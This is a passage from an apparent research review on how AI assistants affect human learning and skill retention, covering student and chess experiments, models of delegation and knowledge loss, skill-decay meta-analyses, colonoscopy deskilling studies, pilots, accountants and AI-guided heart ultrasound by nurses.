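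The Turkish students with the open chatbot and the Middlebury students had nearly the same tool, so the kind of help can't explain the whole conflict either. Many of the Turkish students typed "What is the answer?", whereas most of the Middlebury users asked for explanations of concepts. The tasks may have led to this difference. A student can copy the answer to a mathematics problem and move on, but someone who has to write about CRISPR will probably want to know what it is.

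Having to work alone first doesn't always help, either. In the economics experiment, students who had to read for ten minutes before using the tutor gained 0.13 SD, an effect that could be due to chance, while those who had the tutor from the start gained 0.34 SD.

### Time saved and time used

Contractor and Reyes kept study time nearly constant, so they measured how much students learned in about half an hour. People who use AI at home often finish sooner and do something else. In the Chinese study, the average time on a homework assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45 after students adopted AI. To learn as much from an assignment as before, they would have needed to learn about 42% more per minute.

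This could explain why people gained in the lab but lost at home, and Contractor and Reyes warn that their result doesn't mean wider use of AI would raise learning overall. But it doesn't explain the other losses, because the Turkish students also practised in fixed-length class periods and the programmers with AI weren't reliably faster. The cover-letter writers spent less time and learned more. None of these researchers randomly assigned some people to stop when they finished and others to keep studying, so the evidence on time comes from comparing different experiments.

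### Facts, procedures and the part that AI takes over

The Middlebury students mainly had to learn facts and concepts, while the losses in Turkey and in the fractions experiments involved procedures. This difference plausibly matters because a student who asks how CRISPR finds the right place in the DNA gets the information she needs for the test, but one who asks for the answer to a fraction problem gets a number without practising the steps she will need to carry out.

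The results don't divide neatly between facts and procedures, though. The programmers who used AI did worse on a quiz about concepts, while students in Sierra Leone gained in mathematics and the dental students in China gained in a hands-on skill. Huang and colleagues randomly assigned 187 of the dental students to a week of training with videos alone or with the same videos and ChatGPT, then tested them without help in a virtual-reality simulator. ChatGPT could answer questions about the procedure, but the students still had to handle the instrument themselves.

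It may matter more whether the AI takes over the part that people will later have to do alone. In Turkey, the chatbot solved the kind of problem that appeared on the exam. At Middlebury, it mostly took over drafting, and students spent some of the time they saved on reading. The multiple-choice test covered the reading but not the drafting. The delegating students' essays fit this too, since their advantage disappeared once the students had to write for themselves. The cover letters fit less well, unless reading a good letter can replace some of the practice of writing one.

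By this reasoning, an assistant that converts ounces to grams would only slightly weaken a cook's ability to make the salmon, while one that tells her when to add each ingredient could weaken it more. No experiment here has tested this directly by having an assistant take over different parts of one procedure.

### What the other group was doing

Whether AI appears to improve learning depends on what it is compared with. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) recommends comparing AI-assisted practice to both active practice and no extra practice, because people may learn more with an assistant than with no extra practice, but less than by doing the task themselves.

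The comparison groups in these experiments differed considerably. The Turkish students without AI practiced on problems much like those on the exam, which is hard to improve on as preparation. The Middlebury students without AI spent half their time writing, a slow way to prepare for multiple-choice questions. The dental students with ChatGPT had it in addition to the same videos as everyone else.

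Lira and colleagues randomly assigned people to use an AI tool or one of several alternatives. People learned more with the tool than by practising alone, getting human feedback or searching the web, but no more than from a single AI-written example. The study would have found no benefit if it had compared the tool only with the example.

### A reason to learn

The Middlebury students also had an incentive to learn, since each correct answer earned a ticket in a lottery with thirty $100 prizes. But the essay could earn up to ten tickets and the first test only five, so a student who cared only about the prizes had good reason to let ChatGPT write the essay. Most of the students who used ChatGPT asked it for explanations instead. They had volunteered for what the recruiters called a study on learning, and they worked in a supervised lab where finishing early gained them little.

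Other experiments gave people less reason to learn. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to work as fast as possible, and Liu and colleagues paid people the same however many problems they solved. But in Turkey the practice and the exam both counted towards grades, so the students had a reason to learn, and those who used the open chatbot still did worse on the exam.

None of these researchers randomly varied the reward for learning while keeping the assistant the same, so incentives are the least tested explanation. In Contractor and Reyes's model, students who care less about what they will know afterwards are more willing to delegate. Someone cooking the salmon at home may care less because she has no test the following week and can use the assistant again next time.

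## Does a reliable assistant remove the reason to learn a procedure?

Hwang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a fluent kitchen assistant could take away people's incentive to memorise a recipe. By their reasoning, learning a procedure takes time and effort, and the main reward is not needing help with it later. A good assistant makes help very easy to get, so the reward shrinks and people learn less.

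### When learning pays for itself

Suppose a cook needs 60 extra minutes to learn the salmon recipe by heart, and checking a printed recipe takes her two minutes each time. If she learns it, she will have made up the 60 minutes after 30 dinners. If an assistant cuts each check to half a minute, making up that time takes 120 dinners.

The assistant might also be unavailable one evening because her phone is dead or the connection is down. Suppose this has a 1% chance of happening each time, and she loses an hour because she ruins the fish and has to start again. That adds an average of 0.6 minutes to each dinner. She then loses 1.1 minutes per dinner in total by not knowing the recipe, so she would recover the time spent learning it after about 55 dinners.

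| Help available | Average cost per dinner (minutes) | Dinners before learning pays | If she makes it weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed recipe | 2 | 30 | 7 months |
| Assistant that never fails | 0.5 | 120 | 2 years 4 months |
| Assistant that fails 1% of the time | 1.1 | 55 | 1 year |
| Assistant that fails 0.1% of the time | 0.56 | 107 | 2 years |

In the third row, more than half of the cost comes from the small risk of having no help. A more reliable assistant therefore weakens the case for learning the procedure, even if it is no faster.

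On these figures, not learning can be sensible. A cook who expects to make the salmon 40 times would save 20 minutes by learning the printed recipe. But with an assistant that never fails, getting help would take her 20 minutes in total and learning would take 60, so she would be better off not learning the dish.

However, an assistant may also make learning quicker. If it cut the 60 minutes to 15, the cook would again make up the time spent learning after 30 dinners. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025), an economic model of education, considers AI that reduces the labour of learning while changing what skills are worth. Unlike the cook's calculation, the model accounts for how people often develop persistence through laborious learning and may develop less of it if learning becomes easy.

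### Do people respond to the price of help?

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested part of the argument by charging different prices for help. They had 124 American graduates solve puzzles in which five rules determined the order of six objects. Everyone first worked alone for about eight minutes. During the next 20 minutes, two of three randomly assigned groups could click a button that showed where one object belonged. The help was simulated and always correct. Then everyone worked alone again.

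Participants earned a point for each puzzle they solved, and a point was worth 15 cents while help was available. Each click cost 0.1 points (about 1.5 cents) in one group and 0.18 points (about 2.7 cents) in another.

| Group | Average requests for help | Gain from first to last phase (correct objects per minute) | Time per puzzle in last phase (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | none | 1.95 | 92 |
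| Help at 0.18 points | 3.3 | 1.66 | 87 |
| Help at 0.1 points | 6.7 | 1.32 | 112 |

People who were offered cheaper help bought twice as much of it and improved least. This fits the incentive argument, but the evidence is weak. Even though the researchers tested only for differences in the direction they expected, chance would produce gaps this large up to about 10% of the time. The evidence for slower solving in the last phase is stronger, although the three groups were equally accurate by then.

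Much besides price also mattered. Of the 82 people who could buy help, 33 never did. Among all participants, those who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests didn't predict improvement. People chose how long to try first, so this may partly reflect existing differences between them.

An assistant might also discourage people who aren't using it. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, Tran, Harper and Price (2026) interviewed 13 engineering students taking a compulsory programming course. Because the students knew AI could finish an assignment quickly, they questioned whether their hours were well spent and whether programming would still be useful to them. Yet nearly all said they preferred to learn through effort, though the shortcut tempted them. Before asking about motivation, the interviewers showed them a one-minute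 video of AI writing code, which may have brought these doubts to mind.

By contrast, WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market* reports that in a larger survey from December 2025, most of the nearly 2,000 Americans surveyed said they spent more time learning than before ChatGPT. The increase came mainly from people who saw AI as a way to build skills. People's reports of their own study time are unreliable, and some of that time may have gone into learning to use AI. Still, the survey is evidence against the idea that people generally stop wanting to learn once help is easy to get.

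### Chess players with a button

Chess players have to play their matches without an assistant, so having one in training can't remove their reason to learn. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani used this in a 12-week experiment. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, they recruited 216 chess club members who had all trained for at least a year, about half of them 18 or younger.

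The players practised at home against a chess program matched to their level. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a description of the platform, explains that at certain critical positions the program alerted every player that there was a best move, without revealing it. After the player moved, the program either confirmed that they had found it or showed and explained the move they had missed. A randomly chosen half of the players also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted it.

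After 12 weeks, the players with the button had improved by 30% and the players without it by 64%, according to Poulidis in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The button helped players do better in their training games, but the group without it gradually caught up in those games too. The difference in learning remained in tests some weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* The experiment is one of the few on AI help that included a delayed test.

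The harm came from using the button in positions that were hard but solvable for the player. Asking for help with very easy or very hard positions made little difference. Being shown a move deprives a player of useful practice mainly when she could have found it herself.

Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, that alone would reduce a gain of 64% to about 49%. By this rough estimate, less than half of the gap came from playing less, and the rest came from learning less per game.

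The experiment had no randomly assigned group that practised without tips, so it doesn't show whether the alerts helped. Glessmer notes that players in both groups improved more than club members who hadn't taken part. Those members may have been less keen, but the comparison suggests even the group with the button learned something from the training.

### Knowing better and clicking anyway

The players used the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times per game by the twelfth, though they knew that relying on it had drawbacks. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When asked which kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the players with the button chose no tips, the most common choice.

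The incentive argument doesn't explain this well. It applies to people who weigh the effort of learning and reasonably decide against it, but these players wanted to learn and still had reason to. The benefit of thinking came weeks later, while pressing the button brought immediate relief from a difficult position. The platform's leaderboard, which ranked players partly on performance, may have added to the temptation.

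Being good at chess did not protect players from learning less when they had the button. The loss was smaller for those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but even those who had spent the most time learned less with the button than without it.

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) shows how an extra option can make someone worse off when self-control is unpleasant. Economists usually assume this can't happen, since she can ignore the option. In the paper's model, a junior researcher chooses between a short project that pays now and a long one that pays more later. She can do either project herself or give it to AI, but only doing it herself lets her build skill. Turning down an immediate reward is unpleasant, and in the basic version of the model, the unpleasantness grows with the square of the reward she gives up.

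Suppose someone is choosing between a short project and a long one. Her chance of quick success on the short project is 20% if she works alone and 80% with AI. Once she has AI, choosing the long project means giving up an immediate reward that is four times as large on average, so resisting it takes 16 times as much effort. This is true even if she never uses the AI. Under some conditions, the extra effort makes her drop the long project and do the short one without AI.

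The model also allows for the opposite outcome, in which AI leads someone to learn. Skilled people can earn quick rewards easily, and someone might stay unskilled to avoid that temptation. AI makes quick rewards tempting for unskilled people too, so staying unskilled becomes less comfortable. They may then decide to learn after all, and end up more skilled but no happier.

The chess experiment and the interviews by Tran and colleagues are better evidence that resisting temptation takes effort than Fudenberg and Levine's model, which assumes it. If they are right, some users would welcome an assistant that limited its own help. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, see no apparent economic incentive for AI companies to discourage over-reliance, but some of the chess players would have chosen to get no tips, so there may be some demand for it. Rewarding users for effort may not be enough,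 since a reward of this kind in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) didn't reliably change how hard people using AI felt they had worked.

### Learning without meaning to

In the cook's sums, learning is an hour's work that she decides to do. In practice, many people make a dish repeatedly until they notice they no longer need the recipe. The drivers in Gramann and colleagues' study learned about landmarks although nobody had asked them to, and some of Duggan and Payne's students learned to use the video recorder without expecting a test.

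A cook with no reason to memorise the salmon recipe may therefore still learn it. But if an assistant always gives her the next step, she gets no practice recalling it, whether or not she means to learn it. In the mathematical model in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026), a person who uses AI learns a little from each task, but less than they would by doing it alone. This gap in learning can go unnoticed while the tasks are familiar, as it would for a cook who has only ever used the 20 cm tin.

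### How delegation could feed on itself

Someone who delegates tasks to AI gets less practice, which gives her more reason to delegate next time. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this loop by tracking a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and the share of tasks she delegates. Her skill grows when she does tasks herself and fades when she delegates them. She delegates more when the AI's work is better than hers and less when it is worse.

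If she always delegates the same share of her tasks, *p*, her skill settles at (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + Δ*p*), where Δ measures how strongly skill fades through disuse. This level falls as she delegates more, but without a sudden collapse. With Δ = 2, the value used in most of the paper's illustrations, her skill settles at 0.82 if she delegates a tenth of her tasks and 0.33 if she delegates half.

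The result changes when she adjusts *p* according to how well the AI does. She then ends up either doing everything herself with full skill or delegating everything with none, and a small difference at the start can decide which. If her skill and the AI's are both 0.5, she will lose hers in the long run if she starts by delegating more than a third of her tasks. If both are 0.8, the threshold is one task in nine. For a person with a skill of 0.5 who uses the 0.8 AI, the threshold is one task in nine or fewer.

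Someone less skilled than the AI does better at first by delegating to it, and only later falls behind a person working without AI. Her early results therefore give her little warning of the decline. A better AI can greatly lengthen the period in which she seems to be succeeding.

Some of this follows directly from the model's assumptions. A person in the model considers only current results and never delegates less in order to learn, and any skill she doesn't use fades to nothing. When Huang and Vishnoi let her learn from the AI's work, she keeps some skill. If that learning is as strong as the fading, someone who delegates everything ends up with half the AI's skill.

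They also assume that anyone who practises for long enough will eventually outperform the AI, which guarantees that delegating is the worse choice in the long run. That may be true of some crafts, but nobody becomes better at long division than a calculator. Where the assistant remains better than the person, losing the skill doesn't make the aided work worse, so the case for keeping the skill needs a different reason.

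### When not learning is a mistake

One such reason is that help may be missing when it matters most. If the cook lost ten hours rather than one by being without help, the same 1% risk would make learning worthwhile after about nine uses. The harm in some emergencies can't sensibly be measured in time. A parent whose child is choking has no time to describe the situation to an assistant, so parents need to learn what to do in advance, even though they will probably never have to do it.

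People may also need a skill to notice an assistant's mistakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who delegate may lose the ability both to perform a task and to judge it accurately. Losing that judgment matters most when mistakes don't show in the result. Anyone can taste that a sauce is too salty or see that a shelf slopes, but a badly wired socket can work for years before it causes a fire. The cook's calculation includes only the evenings when she knows she has no help. It leaves out any evening when the assistant is wrong and she doesn't notice, which could do more harm.

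Other skills matter because people build on them, as algebra builds on fractions. A student who skips fractions can't easily foresee the trouble, because she doesn't yet know what algebra involves. Skills also build on each other at work. Most people in the WashU survey agreed that routine junior tasks develop the skills needed for more advanced ones. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models firms that automate such entry-level tasks. In the model, novices then have less contact with the experts who would have passed on skills that are hard to write down, and economic growth can suffer in the long run.

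Someone's decision not to learn can also affect people she never meets. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which good decisions need both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. People usually acquire the two together. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the work, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), gives the example of an engineer who tracks down a rare bug. She mainly benefits from fixing her own system, but if she posts the solution on a public forum, it helps everyone who encounters the bug later.

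If AI fixes a person's system, she has less reason to investigate the problem and won't post an answer on the forum. In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, each person benefits from good advice at the time, but the shared knowledge that makes such advice useful gradually declines. If the AI is accurate enough and people respond by learning much less, general knowledge eventually disappears. Moderately accurate AI can therefore leave people better off than very accurate AI, and the researchers show that deliberately making its recommendations less precise could prevent the loss of general knowledge.

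*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how sharply people cut back on learning. The puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues gives only a hint, because it covered just two prices and 20 minutes of help. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model consists of identical people in generations that never overlap. It therefore leaves out the grandmother who would teach the salmon recipe whether or not she gained from it. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model so that AI produces new knowledge itself, general knowledge shrinks but doesn't vanish. The prediction of collapse is speculative, but it is much easier to accept the more modest claim that people don't count the benefit to others when they decide whether to learn.

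### Phone numbers and long division

Many people who once knew a dozen phone numbers now know two or three, and few adults still divide by hand. Neither change seems to have harmed most of them much. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a long record of similar alarms about earlier technologies as a reason to be cautious about the current alarm about AI.

Phone numbers are unusually safe to forget. People rarely need one except when holding the phone that stores it, a wrong number is obvious as soon as someone answers, and learning one doesn't require knowing another. Assembling a wardrobe is similar. For procedures like these, the incentive argument may be correct and still give little cause for concern. The same is probably true of cooking the salmon, since a cook without the assistant can make something else, although someone who wants to become a good cook has more reason to learn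 it.

Forgetting many procedures is riskier than forgetting any one of them. If a cook uses the same assistant for cooking, repairs and directions, one lost connection takes away her help with all three, so the small risks of forgetting each procedure are no longer independent.

Most people who gave up hand calculation had learned arithmetic first, and they still use part of it. Suppose someone means to multiply 48 by 52 but types 480 instead of 48 and gets 24,960. If she knows that 50 times 50 is 2,500, she can see that the answer is about ten times too big. Someone who never learned to multiply might not notice the mistake.

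## Do people forget procedures they already knew once AI takes over?

People who let AI carry out a procedure they already know risk losing the skill, which is called deskilling. The experiments with programmers and students provide limited evidence about this, because most of them tested people on something they were still learning. But people also forget skills they stop using, even without AI, and psychologists have measured how fast.

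### How fast skills fade without practice

In *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), Corey Tatel and Phillip Ackerman combined 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. Each effect size compares how well people performed a skill at the end of training and after a break. All the skills involved movement, such as giving chest compressions or putting a golf ball, so cooking a recipe would count but reciting it would not.

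With little or no practice, people lost half of their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gain in speed after about 13 months. On tests that scored speed and accuracy together, they lost half of their gain after about 11 months.

The figure of 6.5 months reflects both an initial loss and a monthly decline in accuracy. The straight line that best fits the results starts with a loss of 0.25 standard deviations (SD) at the moment training ends, then falls by about 0.08 SD a month. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind the article, put the average gain in accuracy from training at 1.49 SD. Half of that is about 0.75 SD. Subtracting the initial loss leaves 0.5 SD, which takes a little over six months to lose at the monthly rate. Without the initial loss, losing half the gain would take more than nine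 months.

Suppose training raises a cook's score from 40 to 64 points on a test with an SD of 16. According to the line, she loses 4 points at once and then about 1.3 points a month. After six months she scores about 52, so she has lost about half of what she gained.

The dissertation also gives the share of the original gain that people would still have after longer breaks.

| Months with little or no practice | Accuracy | Speed | Both scored together |
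|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 83% | 69% |
| 6 | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 9 | 36% | 62% | 54% |
| 12 | 20% | 52% | 46% |
| 15 | 5% | 42% | 39% |

A straight line can't be quite right at either end. Nobody loses a quarter of a standard deviation (SD) the instant training stops, so the early drop probably means that people forget faster in the first days than later. At two years, the line predicts a loss of 2.1 SD in accuracy, which is more than people gained from training, so the loss must slow down at some point. Tatel also tried curves, which fitted the accuracy results better, but they implied that people start to improve again after a long enough break, so he kept the line.

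The table's figures for long breaks are also based on less evidence than they appear to be. More than a quarter of the results came from tests within two days of training, and nearly half within a week. Results varied widely even for breaks of the same length, and the length of the break explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy. Some skills fade much faster than average. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills.

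The studies measured how much people forgot after a training course, so the averages apply better to recent trainees than to people who have done a job for twenty years.

### What changes the rate

Occasional practice during the break seems to help. When people had a few chances to use the skill, their accuracy declined more slowly, by about 0.06 SD a month. Earlier tests counted as practice, so testing people now and then may help them keep a skill. Tatel found no such benefit for speed, though few of the speed studies included any such practice.

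Accuracy also seemed to fade faster when researchers had told people to aim for speed rather than accuracy. Tatel doubts that these people really lost more skill. They may have balanced speed and accuracy differently when they came back, for instance by hurrying more than they had at the end of training.

People also remembered real-world skills better than artificial laboratory tasks, and complex tasks better than simple ones. These two findings overlap because the real-world tasks tended to be more complex. Tatel suggests that people put more effort into learning a complex task and so remember it better. Many of these comparisons were statistically significant only for some types of score, so he treats the findings as tentative.

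A cook who uses an assistant most evenings still practises part of the skill, so she may forget more slowly than these averages suggest. But using an assistant could also change how she cooks without it, and studies of disuse can't measure that change.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence on AI and deskilling. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and looks for growths called polyps. Some of these are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

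In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. They used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change so that the doctors could get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

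Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues think doctors who are used to AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they used AI, as if waiting for it to point something out.

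Forgetting from lack of practice is a less likely explanation, because the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI during those three months. If AI did cause the fall, it probably changed how carefully they looked.

### What else could explain the fall

The study had no comparison group of centres that went without AI over the same months, so other changes that winter could have affected the result. For example, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the second three. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

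The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Their median age was 59 rather than 62, and adenomas are much more common in older people. But more of them were men, who have more adenomas, so the known differences partly cancel out. The reason for the examination was missing for 37% of patients, so it is hard to know how similar the two groups were.

The results with AI raise the same doubt. In the later months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations in which they had AI, compared with 28.4% earlier, without it. AI normally increases this rate, by an average of 8 percentage points in an analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. So either the doctors had got so much worse that AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap between the two rates could be due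 to chance.

Budzyń and colleagues favour deskilling as the explanation. They conclude that if doctors do worse on days without AI because they have grown used to having it, trials that compare days with and without AI will exaggerate how much AI improves on ordinary practice.

They also mention regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually high detection rate over three months has probably had some luck with its patients, and its rate will tend to fall afterwards. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, did have the largest fall, 12 percentage points. Regression to the mean could explain why rates fell more at some centres than others, but not why they fell at all four, unless the first three months were unusually good everywhere.

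Doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, per examination as before. The numbers were small, so the study can't rule out a decline in detection.

The study measured whether doctors spotted growths, not whether they could follow a procedure. The AI didn't steer the camera or tell anyone what to do next. The closest measure of the procedure itself is how often doctors failed to reach the far end of the bowel. This happened four times before AI was introduced and eight times afterwards, which is too few to compare.

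### Have other studies found the same loss?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Two studies published in 2026 looked for the same effect and did not find it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres across 5,013 colonoscopies. This measure doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

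| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, and after adjusting for the patients they saw, neither group differed reliably from its starting point. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so a loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

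Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after AI was no longer available, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The harm might disappear once doctors know they won't have AI. The Norwegian study can't confirm this, because it didn't measure how the doctors performed without AI during the months they used it. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without, so they may never have relied on it.

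The less experienced doctors' results are harder to interpret. On average, their last period came about 17 months after their first, and they would probably have improved in that time anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last period.

The other study is closer to the Polish design, because doctors used AI for some patients and worked without it for others. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. In examinations without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept getting better, and those who had been weaker showed no significant change. This counts against the idea that alternating between AI and no AI always makes doctors careless. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, and nobody knows how much they would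 have improved if AI had never been introduced.

The Polish result is therefore a warning, but nobody has yet replicated it. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then compare how the two groups perform on similar patients with the AI switched off.

### Pilots who can fly but lose their place

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. Autopilots fly most of a typical journey, so pilots get little practice flying by hand. For a 2014 paper, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747 simulator, with different amounts of automation.

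The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft and read its instruments well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks involved in flying. Without a map display, some lost track of where the aircraft was. Others struggled to decide which navigational step came next or to recognise that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds tended to wander while the automation was on did worse on these mental tasks.

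Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so their study doesn't prove that anyone had lost a skill. Some pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map. But the pattern agrees with a 1998 review of forgetting by Winfred Arthur and colleagues. According to Tatel, the review found that people lost more of their ability on mental tasks than on physical ones.

The pilot results are more relevant to guided procedures than the colonoscopy results are, because the pilots had trouble knowing what to do next, which is the part an assistant handles for a cook. If cooks are like the pilots, a cook who follows spoken guidance for years will keep her knife skills but get stuck when she has to remember what goes into the pan after the garlic.

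### Accountants without their software

In office work, the mental steps are nearly the whole task. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studies information systems, and his colleagues described in 2018 what happened to a group of accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade. The software did not use AI. When it was taken from them, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*

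The accountants' work is closer to following a procedure than spotting polyps is, and they had gone without practice for much longer than the Polish doctors. But this is a single case, with no test scores from before the software arrived. A firm usually hires new people over ten years, and any accountant who joined after the software was introduced may never have learned the task by hand. That would be never-skilling rather than forgetting, although the firm would face the same problem without the software.

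In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a later account of an accounting firm, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that workers and managers can both fail to notice this kind of loss. As people come to trust the software, they pay less attention to what it does, keep up their own knowledge less and check its results less carefully. While the software works, nothing goes wrong that would reveal the change.

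### What people say about their own skills

In a survey of American health-care workers published in June 2026, 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses said they were worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI, Scientific American reports. These figures are much more striking than those in the colonoscopy studies, but they measure worry rather than loss of skill. Some doctors may worry without having lost any skill themselves, perhaps because they have read about the loss in Poland.

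People who say their skills have already faded give somewhat stronger evidence. Tatel describes two such cases, neither of which involved AI. Military doctors returning from deployment had less confidence in procedures they had seldom done while away. Trainee doctors returning from a period of research felt that their surgical skills had slipped, and their supervisors thought so too. The supervisors' opinion is more useful than the trainees' own because a supervisor can compare someone's work now with her work a year ago. But the supervisors also knew who had been away and may have expected a decline.

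Surveys are a good way to find out which skills people feel unsure of, and so which ones to test. They can't establish how much skill anyone has lost, and reassuring answers are no more reliable than worried ones. The Turkish students who learned less with the open chatbot didn't notice, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues would expect many accountants to say their skills were fine until they had to do the work by hand.

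### How quickly a lost skill comes back

Relearning a skill usually takes less time than learning it did. Some of the earliest evidence comes from psychologists who experimented on themselves. Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Another group of researchers practised typing every day for five months, and one of them tested himself again 25 and 50 years later, the last time when he was over 80. Tatel summarises this early work as showing that, after a long break, people performed worse than before on their first attempts but needed less practice to regain their old level than they had needed to reach it.

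He thinks the saying that you never forget how to ride a bicycle is about relearning. An adult who gets on a bicycle after many years wobbles at first but is soon riding normally. Many studies of forgetting give people several attempts and report one average score. The later attempts include some relearning, so the average understates how badly the first one went. In 378 of the 1,352 results in the dissertation, people did better after the break than at the end of their training. Most of those breaks lasted a week or less, and the test may have served as more practice.

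Fast relearning makes losing a skill less serious when there is time for a few bad attempts. A cook who has forgotten how to cook salmon can overcook it once and get it right the following week, and an accountant can usually spend a day relearning a calculation by hand. But fast relearning doesn't help someone whose first attempt has to succeed. When a person's heart has stopped, the quality of the first chest compressions may decide whether they survive.

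Tatel cites research on soldiers who had learned to operate a tank's gun or missile launcher. They got worse without practice, and simple refresher exercises often failed to restore what they had known.

None of the three colonoscopy studies tracked how long doctors took to recover after their detection fell. If the Polish doctors were only paying less attention, they might have recovered within days of losing the AI, since they would have had nothing to relearn. The accountants had forgotten steps, so they would have needed instruction or old records to work from. Those who had once done the work by hand could probably relearn it fairly quickly, but anyone who joined after the software arrived would be learning it for the first time.

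## Can AI assistants bring new procedures within people's reach?

Many people who use an assistant for a procedure could not do it before, so they have no skill to lose. Hwang and colleagues had these people in mind when they suggested that assistants would raise the baseline of what people can learn. This could mean that more people can carry out a procedure with help, that help gets more people to start learning it, or that more people end up able to do it alone.

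Researchers can test whether an AI assistant helps a beginner adjust a bicycle brake by comparing her repair with that of a similar person who has only a manual. To learn whether assistants get more people started, they have to count how many people attempt the repair, and keep at it, with and without an assistant available. An assistant could let many people fix a brake without teaching any of them how, so researchers who want to know whether more people end up able to do it alone have to take the assistant away and test everyone, including those who never tried.

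### Heart scans by nurses

Some of the best evidence that AI help widens access to procedures comes from ultrasound scans of the heart. The operator presses a probe against the chest and tilts it until the screen shows the heart from one of several standard angles. Learning to do this usually takes a lot of practice. AI guidance software analyzes the live image and gives the operator instructions for moving the probe.

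Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues tested such software in New York and Bordeaux with eight nurses who had never used ultrasound (*Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, 2025). After half a day of training and practice on up to nine patients, each nurse scanned 30 patients, and an expert scanned the same patients without the software. Five cardiologists judged the images without knowing who had made them. All 240 of the nurses' scans were good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber), the size of the right ventricle, and whether there was fluid around the heart. The cardiologists could assess a large vein below the heart in 78% of the nurses' scans, compared with 98% of the experts'.

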